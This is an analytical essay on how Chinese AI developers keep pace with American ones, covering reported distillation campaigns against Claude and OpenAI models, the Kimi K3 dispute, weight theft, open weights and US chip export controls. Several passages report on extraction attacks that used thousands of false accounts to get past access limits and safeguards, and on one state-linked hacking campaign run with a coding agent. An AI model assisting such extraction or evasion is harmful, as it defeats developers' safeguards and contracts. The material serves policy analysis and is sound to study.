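The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that both companies were active throughout the three months. DeepSeek made almost six times as many exchanges per day in July as Anthropic had reported for DeepSeek's whole earlier campaign.

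These counts cover more than training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as coming from their own models. The two companies saved some of these exchanges for training, but others may have served only to answer customers. Z.ai used Claude largely to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also used it to help build its training software.

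OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a much smaller operation aimed at its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but did not say how many requests had succeeded. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out that OpenAI also offered no hard evidence for the link.

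Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic has long supported export restrictions, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) noted, and it wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation. Anthropic argues that copying makes Chinese developers look more independent, and chip controls less effective, than they are. This could be true, but it also supports restrictions Anthropic already favored.

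The Reuters investigation is valuable because much of its evidence comes from Chinese sources. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and reported in November 2026 that distillation had spread from research into mainstream industry. In one paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. The documents show that distillation is common and often done openly, but they do not confirm Anthropic's numbers, and the published examples mostly involve older American models.

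### Accusations and replies

US Commerce Department officials made the same complaint at talks in Chengdu in July 2026, telling Chinese regulators that some of the collection might be intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but they made no concrete commitments, The Straits Times reported.

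US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions later that month. In August, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical magazine, dismissed the American accusations and presented distillation as a way to keep AI open to everyone. By September, Beijing was promising "countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to hold back Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

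Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict training competing systems on their models' outputs, so the dispute is partly about broken contracts and false identities. An American start-up, Thinking Machines, has also reportedly used outputs from a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to make some of the early training data for its Inkling model.

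### Kimi K3

The dispute is hardest to settle for Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled on 16 July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model, and came within about four months of the frontier on Epoch AI's index, though Moonshot has only about 300 employees.

K3 is divided into 896 specialised parts, called experts, and uses only 16 at a time, so it needs much less compute to run than its size suggests. Moonshot also changed how information passes through the model. According to The Indian Express, Moonshot says its design changes make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute and data into capability.

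Moonshot had released K2 a year earlier. A 2.5-fold gain in a year is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range for how much the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, so Moonshot's claim is quite believable. But a gain that small means the design changes alone would not explain how K3 came so close to the leaders, although Moonshot may also have gained from better data.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said a week after the launch that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to help develop K3. He cited government information but did not publish it. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence. Moonshot denied that K3 was a product of distillation.

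Some public evidence supports the accusation. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its responses, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a model might also learn to do this from the many Claude conversations on the internet. Anthropic's count of 23 million exchanges is stronger evidence if Anthropic attributed them correctly, but some of the exchanges happened too late to affect K3.

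OpenAI's evidence tells us even less about K3. The campaign it described began in July and peaked more than a week after K3's launch.

Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, reported that some experts doubted Fable could have been the main source, because Anthropic had released it only weeks before K3. A few weeks is too little time to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch, but it might be enough to improve one that is nearly finished. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

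The main argument that distillation doesn't fully explain K3 is that it cannot supply most of what went into the model. Moonshot still had to design a very large model, train it on general text and keep its chips working together. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that the results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, credited a small, very talented team with strong research in reinforcement learning, model design and data.

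Compute may explain part of the result too. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used similar ones in Thailand.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude clearly explained some of K3's capabilities, but nowhere near all of them. He judged K3 to be further behind in its initial training on general text than in the later training that teaches a model to use its knowledge. One would expect this if Moonshot had built the base model itself and distilled from Claude in the later stages. He also noted that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index matched the existing trend for Chinese models, and that the model's size explained many of its gains.

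Mowshowitz's account fits the evidence best, but it doesn't show how much weaker K3 would have been without Claude's outputs. To find out, Moonshot would have to train the same base model without them and compare the result with K3.

For GLM-5.3, Z.ai kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and improved only the later training, where distillation should help most. Lambert nevertheless argues in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that distillation was not the major factor. Z.ai says it used more practice tasks and more compute, and Lambert points out that a company can't simply distil the systems needed to run reinforcement learning. He thinks release speed matters more, since Z.ai probably publishes a finished model within days while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months.

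However, Anthropic's report says that Z.ai used Claude to write practice tasks, solve them and judge answers, so a stronger model can contribute to reinforcement learning even though the student model has to do the practising. It also says that Z.ai distilled another American developer's best model for hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3.

### Dependence on the leader's releases

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the gains from distillation "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not say precisely how large they were, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

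A follower can distil only models that the leader lets people use. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. If copying accounts for much of a follower's speed, that speed is weak evidence of how fast it would advance alone, or after a leader slowed down.

Some Chinese developers worry about this dependence. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling other developers' models. According to a Chinese media report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said that distilling Claude could at best keep closing the gap with American models and would make it hard to surpass them. Another report said he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 had similarly warned that too much distillation could leave developers waiting for other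 people's breakthroughs.

A former ByteDance researcher said that some laboratories had copied Claude "just to be fast" instead of building their own infrastructure. This suggests that distillation sometimes replaces work that a company could do itself with more time and chips. Losing access to Claude would slow such a company at first, but might push it to do that work.

Tighter defences may soon provide a test. Anthropic said in October 2026 that new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning distillers extracted from Claude by 90 to 99 percent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects from its own models. Z.ai had already switched to another American model, and to an older Claude, after Fable's safeguards spoiled its attempts to copy hacking skills. Lambert thinks stopping distillation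 completely is almost impossible while companies sell access to their best models.

None of this shows that Chinese laboratories have slowed down. Tom's Hardware suggested a nine-month lag if distillation became harder, but that was a forecast. Raschka's estimate of a three-month lag in early December shows no slowdown, but developers may have finished much of the training for the models it covers before the new safeguards took effect. The models they release in 2027 will be better evidence.

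### Stealing weights and methods

A follower that stole a model's weights would gain all of the model's capabilities and would not need to train a student model. It would still need chips to run the stolen model, and would not learn how to build the next one. Stolen methods don't provide a working model, but they can save a developer many failed experiments and remain useful for later models.

The clearest public case is a theft of methods. In January 2026, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer on 14 counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken more than 1,000 files about Google's AI supercomputers while secretly serving as chief technology officer of a start-up in China, according to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The conviction shows that such theft happens, but not that the stolen files helped anyone build a frontier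 model.

Weights have leaked at least once. Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. Llama was not at the frontier, and frontier developers now guard their weights more closely. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, by 2025 OpenAI kept its internal systems offline unless staff had explicit approval to connect them, added biometric access controls, and let employees see only the projects they had clearance for.

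Theft matters for arguments about restraint because it could spread a model that its developer never released. Distillation can do this only with access to the model's answers.

### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back. A developer that sells access to a model can suspend an account or add a safeguard, but it has no control over copies of published weights on other people's computers. Users can also retrain those copies to stop them from refusing requests.

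Open weights also reach countries that have little prospect of training such a model themselves. If a Chinese company distils a closed American model and publishes the resulting model's weights, people who never had access to the original can get part of its ability.

Hardware can still be a serious obstacle. If each of K3's parameters takes up half a byte, the weights alone need 1.4 terabytes of memory (2.8 trillion × 0.5). An Nvidia DGX B200, a server with eight AI chips, has about that much chip memory, so K3 needs a larger system to leave room for the calculations. A government or company can rent one, but a hobbyist's gaming computer is far too small. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, so its weights would need roughly a quarter of the memory.

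Z.ai tried to manage the danger by releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. It gave the model to selected security partners first, then offered wider access, and planned to publish the weights about two weeks after the announcement. This gives defenders a short head start. Lambert doubts that such precautions matter much when anyone will soon be able to download the model.

Chinese companies have commercial reasons to give their models away. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, argues that few customers would pay for closed Chinese models that trail the frontier, and that Chinese companies lack the compute to serve many users themselves. Publishing the weights lets other companies provide the chips. Moonshot had to stop accepting new users a few days after K3's launch, which supports his point about compute. If Ball is right, American chip controls have unintentionally encouraged Chinese companies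 to release open models.

Companies also need Beijing's permission, or at least its tolerance. Ball attributes Beijing's attitude mostly to a failure to take the risks of powerful AI seriously. He has an interest in presenting open release as a mistake, because his employer sells closed models that compete with free ones. Beijing also has an economic motive. It wants factories and other businesses to use cheap AI, so it encourages them to fine-tune and distil models.

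These reasons may weaken as Chinese models improve. Alibaba has kept the weights of its top Qwen models closed since late 2025, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. K3 cost $0.94 per task in Artificial Analysis' tests, close to the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so Moonshot can apparently charge almost as much as an American rival. After K3's launch, Moonshot told investors it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months, and shareholders may be less willing to let other companies earn money from hosting its models. Moonshot still publishes weights, including those of its newer K3.1 Pro.

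## What chip controls have changed

American chip controls have probably left Chinese developers short of computing power, and several of them say so. Even so, Chinese models stayed about seven months behind American ones on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, while the US government repeatedly changed the rules, mostly to tighten them. For the controls to have slowed Chinese AI, they must have reduced China's compute, the shortage must have held developers back, and Chinese models must have ended up further behind than they would have been otherwise. The evidence is weaker for each of these claims than for the one before it.

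### The rules from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and some machines for making them. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip that stayed within the limits until BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them a year later. The 2023 rule also covered chips shipped to other countries for companies based in China, according to National Law Review (2026).

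The United States has tried to hold back Chinese chipmaking since at least 2018, when it began urging the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits, to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment. The United States also banned sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips need.

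In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers with different access to American chips. Exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. This seems to have opened a loophole. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, Feith (2026) said that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia could apparently buy Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips for months. The US Bureau of Industry and Security stated on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

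The policy on weaker chips changed several times. The administration blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and approved sales of the much stronger H200 in December. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application separately, and an American laboratory must test the chips. China may receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers do.

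Beijing then told its companies not to buy H200s unless they had to. On 22 April 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that Nvidia had sold none to China (Kumar and Sahu, 2026, *From Chips to LLMs*).

Under the rule of 16 November 2026, anyone supplying advanced chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know that it rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent company. Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is American. The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

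### What 750 chips can do

BIS set the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). For one chip,

TPP = 2 × M × n,

where M is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second at its peak, and n is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do 989.5 trillion steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. The threshold is therefore

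12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

For the newer B200, National Law Review calculates that 334 chips are enough to exceed it.

Without a licence, a Chinese company can still rent enough computing power to train a model like DeepSeek's V3, but slowly. V3's official training run used 2.788 million chip-hours. That would take about five months on the 758 similar chips a company can rent without a licence, compared with less than two months on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek had. SK Telecom used up to twice as many chips as the licence threshold allows for its first Korean national model, which was well behind the frontier.

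The rule adds up chips at different sites only if the sites are linked. It also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. BIS will decide licence applications case by case, so the rule could turn out to be strict or lax.

Some data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule therefore had very little time to affect any model released by early December 2026.

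### Where Chinese developers get their computing power

Analysts often measure chips in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit calculations by that of an H100. The unit doesn't account for memory or the connections between chips, so it is only a rough guide to how useful a chip is.

China buys many of its chips legally. In 2024, it reportedly imported about a million chips that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). In 2026, Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI work, 80,000 Hours reports. These cards are normally used for gaming and design, and their performance falls just under the export limits. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) found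 that the 2025 controls limited exports to a performance level that the best chips had passed in 2020. Allowing exports of the H200 raised the limit to a level that the best chips had passed in 2024.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The lower end has fairly good support, because indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000. The rest of the median estimate allows for undetected smuggling.

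Customs records provide a partial check on Epoch AI's median estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes an order of servers with 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought 64,000 H100s, about a tenth of Epoch AI's median. Other routes would have to account for the rest. In March 2026, for example, American prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert $2.5 billion of servers to China.

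Enforcement seems to make a difference. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of that trade may have moved elsewhere.

Renting is probably the largest and least understood channel. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post from May 2026, estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is almost certainly far too high, because it is more than half of all the compute the big American cloud companies own. Cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, but some of the known deals are large. ByteDance runs a cluster of top Nvidia chips in Norway, and Tencent rents from Oracle.

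Chinese chips make up a growing share of chip sales in China. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan (2026) testified to the US House of Representatives that they accounted for 41 percent in 2025, about half of that from Huawei. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90 percent. A larger domestic share doesn't necessarily mean China has plenty of chips, since Huawei's share also rises when Nvidia sells less.

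Estimates of Huawei's output seem to conflict because they use different units. Chan cites an expected 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. Feith cites the Institute for Progress, which expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s, against 6.89 million for the United States. A closely related Huawei chip, the 950DT, is about half as fast as an H100, based on figures in Tom's Hardware. The B300 has about 3.4 times the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100. If the 950PR is as fast as the 950DT, 750,000 of them equal about 110,000 B300s, near the middle of the institute's range. Huawei's output in 2026 would then be about 2 percent of America's.

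Two bottlenecks limit China's production of AI chips. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print fine circuits in several passes with older equipment, and only about 20 percent of the chips from its most advanced process are usable, according to Kumar and Sahu. Memory is also scarce. Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its 2026 AI chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest. A shell company obtained more than 2 million chips for Huawei from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC before 2025, in breach of the controls.

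### Did the controls reduce China's compute?

Chip controls have almost certainly limited China's AI computing power, though nobody knows by how much. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a smaller share than before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI also found that the five largest American owners raised their share from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent.

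The widely quoted sixteenfold American advantage in computing power depends on which chips are counted as China's. American cloud companies own about 16 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's smuggling report implies that China had about 1.2 million from legal purchases and domestic production at the end of 2025. The table adds the other channels and shows the lag that compute alone would produce, assuming that each year budgets grow 4.1-fold and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold.

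| What counts as China's compute | H100-equivalents | American advantage | Lag from compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and domestic chips | 1.2 million | 13-fold | 12 months |
| The same plus smuggled chips (median estimate) | 1.9 million | 9-fold | 10 months |
| The same plus rented chips (lowest estimate) | 2.5 million | 6-fold | 9 months |

These comparisons are crude because American cloud companies serve customers all over the world. But they suggest that uncounted chips could account for some of the progress that seems to come from copying. With a sixteenfold gap, the predicted lag is about twice the measured one. The two lags are much closer if the gap is sixfold, which leaves much less of a difference to attribute to copying.

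The gap has causes besides the controls. Chan notes that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, Alibaba would have bought fewer than Microsoft. But money was not every company's main problem. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." The smuggling supports this, because companies that could buy the chips legally would have little reason to pay smugglers.

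The controls on chipmaking tools may have had the larger effect. AI Frontiers argues that without them, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019, bought many more with state support, and probably become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. This is quite speculative, since Samsung and Intel both have EUV machines and still make far fewer advanced AI chips than TSMC. SMIC might have struggled too, but it would have struggled less than it has with older machines.

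Beijing caused part of the recent shortage. Kumar and Sahu report that the United States had approved ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so full orders would have added 750,000 H100-equivalents, more than the median estimate of the total smuggled by the end of 2025. Feith suggests that some officials wanted to push developers towards Huawei, while others were holding out for better American chips or already getting them by other routes.

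### Did the shortage slow developers down?

Tencent warned in November 2026 that the new chip rule could delay a future model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported that Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, had missed its planned November release, according to two people familiar with the company who spoke to Reuters. One of them said the rule could push the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

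The delay is so far only weak evidence about the effect of chip controls. The same person blamed it partly on American safeguards against distillation, and the rule took effect only on 19 November, when the model was nearly due. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4 that month, built on a base model a quarter the size of the one planned for GLM-5.5.

Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers. A person familiar with its operations said that losing all foreign access could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to 12 or more, and that capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot has also reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

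A longer interval between releases would raise Moonshot's average lag even if each new model came just as close to the frontier at launch. Suppose it releases a model every six months, each four months behind the frontier at launch. Just before the next release it is ten months behind, so its average lag is seven months. With a release every 12 months, the average is ten. China's overall lag would grow less if other Chinese companies released good models in between.

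These accounts come from people who may want the rule relaxed, and most are forecasts. There is also good reason to expect a shortage to slow research, because most of an AI developer's compute goes to experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Both Chinese companies still spent much more on experiments than on final training, although they could study American developers' earlier work. Epoch AI concludes that copying does not remove the need for experiments.

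AI Frontiers took the opposite view in July 2025, when it judged that chip controls had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models. It cited benchmarks on which Chinese and American models scored close together, and reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may have been idle, many of them in data centres that state-owned companies managed badly. Companies like DeepSeek could still have been short of chips, because those in poorly run provincial data centres are not much use for a large training run.

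### Training a model and running it

A developer trains a model once, but has to run it every time a customer asks a question. A company with too few chips can therefore build a strong model but be unable to offer it widely. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its models after R1 came out in January 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business, said in 2025 that shortages could slow adoption by limiting access to models or raising their cost.

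Benchmark scores barely reflect a shortage of computing power for serving users. Testing a model takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to serve millions of people, so the lag on Epoch AI's index would be the same whether the model had a hundred million users or a waiting list.

Controls also affect training and use through different parts of a chip. To write each new token, a model must read its active parameters from memory, so memory speed often matters more than processing speed. If these parameters take up 40 gigabytes, a chip that reads 4 terabytes a second can produce at most 100 tokens a second for a single user. Huawei's 950DT reads at about that speed, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's newest Rubin chip reads about 20 terabytes a second, enough for 500 tokens. The H20 attracted Chinese companies because its memory was fast, even though its processor was weak. The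 ban on high-bandwidth memory could therefore limit China's use of AI models at least as much as its training of them.

China has made more progress in running models on domestic chips than in training them. DeepSeek and Huawei worked together before V4's release so that the model would run on Huawei's chips, but accounts differ on which chips DeepSeek used to train it. CNAS counted only two notable models developed in China and trained on Chinese chips by 2025. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly for weeks, and the software for Chinese chips is often unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

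A shortage of chips for running models also slows reinforcement learning, a part of training that consists largely of running the model. As developers rely more on reinforcement learning, Chinese companies may have to choose more often between serving customers and improving their next model.

### Scarcity as a spur

Critics of the controls argue that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient. Chan writes that they built models that use only a fraction of their parameters at once, and compressed the numbers inside them to as little as 4 bits each, largely because they had to. Chatham House adds that frontier progress depends less and less on raw computing power, so chip controls should become somewhat less effective.

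Epoch AI points out in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that Chinese developers publish many of their methods, so American companies with ten times the compute can use them too. It adds that companies with a lot of compute developed many of the biggest advances, including reasoning models. Chip scarcity may have made Chinese companies better at saving compute without bringing them closer to the frontier than plentiful chips would have.

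The argument about domestic chips is stronger. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a more unified and urgent push for self-sufficiency since the controls began. Chan expects the controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term but thinks they may speed up Chinese chipmaking later.

Some of the best evidence comes from 2007, when the United States restricted exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. Because the rule narrowly left out some similar goods, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) could compare Chinese companies affected by the controls with companies that used the goods left out. The affected companies imported much less of the restricted goods, but raised their research spending by 49 percent and their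 patenting by 41 percent.

That is good evidence that controls can stimulate research in the country they target, but it is less clear that the research would produce a substitute for an EUV machine. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away. Beijing's chip programmes also predate the controls. Feith, who favours tighter controls, points out that China came to dominate solar panels and electric cars without comparable restrictions. Beijing may have wanted its own chips anyway and tried harder once the controls left it no choice.

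Another objection is that controls harm the countries imposing them because their chip companies lose revenue and have less to spend on research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a study by Andreas Schumacher, looked for signs of this in the 30 American and allied companies that made up a leading semiconductor share index on 30 September 2024.

Schumacher read transcripts of the companies' calls with investors and sorted the companies by whether they said the 2019 restrictions on Huawei or the October 2022 controls had affected them. The remaining companies served as a comparison group. He then compared total research spending in the two years before and after each set of controls, giving every company equal weight so that the largest would not dominate.

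| Controls | Companies | Change in research spending | Change in patent filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Affected | about +30% | +21% |
| 2019 | Not affected | about +30% | +12% |
| 2022 | Affected | +68% | not yet known |
| 2022 | Not affected | +27% | not yet known |

Patent offices publish applications about 18 months after filing, so the study had no usable patent figures for 2022. No company said in its calls that the controls had reduced its innovation.

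This is evidence against large and immediate harm, but the 68 percent figure doesn't show that controls increase research. The companies affected in 2022 were the ones selling chips and equipment for AI, and demand for these soared after ChatGPT came out that November. Without controls, their research budgets might have grown even faster. Choosing companies that were in the index in 2024 could also leave out any that had done badly and dropped out. The study covers only chip companies outside China, so it doesn't show whether the controls slowed Chinese AI.

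*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) is more pessimistic. It uses an economic model to estimate that American companies could lose about $77 billion of chip sales in the first year after a complete break with China, which would leave them less to spend on research. Such a break would be much more drastic than the actual controls. The two studies are compatible if moderate controls during a boom do little harm and a total ban would do a lot.

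### What a steady lag can tell us

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. The period before October 2022, when they began, is a poor comparison because ChatGPT had not been released and few companies anywhere were spending heavily on large language models. Comparisons with other countries are not much help either. France's Mistral can buy any chip it can afford and is still at least about as far behind as the leading Chinese developers, so a lag of several months is possible without chip controls.

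The critics' best evidence is that Chinese models did not fall steadily further behind American ones under the controls. Kumar and Sahu write that the gap in chips widened while the gap in models shrank, but their claim about models relies partly on Stanford's 2.7 percent figure, which is a poor measure of capability. Epoch AI's estimate, an average lag of seven months since 2023, is more reliable.

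It does not show that they had no effect, because a constant disadvantage in compute should produce a constant lag. Suppose that the controls left China with a third of the compute it would otherwise have had. Under the same assumptions as in the table, the extra lag is

ln 3 ÷ ln(4.1 × 3) ≈ 0.44 years,

or about five months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the extra lag is between three and four months. Once China's compute had settled at that lower level, the lag would stay five months longer than without controls but would not keep growing. A seven-month lag could then consist of two months that would have existed anyway and five that the controls added. The factor of three is invented, and no published estimate can replace it with much confidence.

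*Keeping up with the GPTs* similarly speculates that the lag has not changed much because the ratio between American and Chinese compute budgets has not changed much. But the largest American training runs have pulled somewhat further ahead of the largest Chinese ones, and Epoch AI's ownership figures show China's share falling. If the compute gap did grow, something else must have held the lag steady, perhaps more distillation, more rented chips or the arrival of reasoning models, which gave everyone a large gain at about the same time.

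The steady lag could also mean that the controls hardly mattered because they were easy to avoid. From 2022 to 2026, Chinese developers could stockpile chips, buy weakened versions, smuggle better ones or rent the best. Their progress in those years is a poor guide to how they would do if the United States closed most of these routes at once.

The remote-access rule may be a better test, because it affects some Chinese companies more than others. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than their competitors, Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been building systems with Huawei on its chips. If the rule matters, Moonshot and Alibaba should slow down more than the other two after February 2027. Tighter safeguards against distillation will complicate the comparison, because they arrived at about the same time and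 also affect the companies unequally. Moonshot is already looking for computing power in Europe, where large rentals would need a licence too, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

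## What happens when a model is withheld

Chip controls limit what a follower can build, and developers and governments can also withhold what the leader has already built. A developer can withhold its method, its weights or access to the model, or decide not to build the model at all. Each choice blocks different ways for a follower to catch up, though people tend to treat them as one decision about whether to release a model.

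### Four ways of holding back

| What the developer does | What becomes harder for others | What others can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its method secret | Following a published recipe | Distil the model, hire the developer's staff, or work out a method themselves |
| Keeps the weights | Downloading, retraining and running the model | Distil the model if they can use it, steal the weights, or train their own |
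| Limits who may use the model | Distilling it or attacking people with it | Get in under a false name, steal the weights, or train their own |
| Does not build the model | Distilling, stealing or misusing it | Train their own |

None of these forms of restraint stops a rival with enough chips and skilled people from training its own model. Secrecy about methods can slow the rival down, as Cottier thought the delays in publishing on GPT-3 and Gopher did. Withholding the weights or limiting access slows it only by giving it less to copy. A developer that announces a model but withholds it also shows rivals that such a model can be built. A developer that restricts a model can still use it, so the fear of being overtaken applies mainly to not building one.

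Limits on users work only if the developer knows who its users are. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by companies from China or other barred countries. This stopped Chinese companies from openly buying access through foreign subsidiaries. That same month, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The distillers of 2026 got access through thousands of false accounts. An ownership rule keeps out customers who are honest about who they are and gives the developer grounds to expel any it catches lying.

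### GPT-2 and its replicas

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and said it would not release the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published a paper describing the model, along with the weights of a version less than a tenth of the size. It released a larger version in May, a still larger one in August, and the full model on 5 November.

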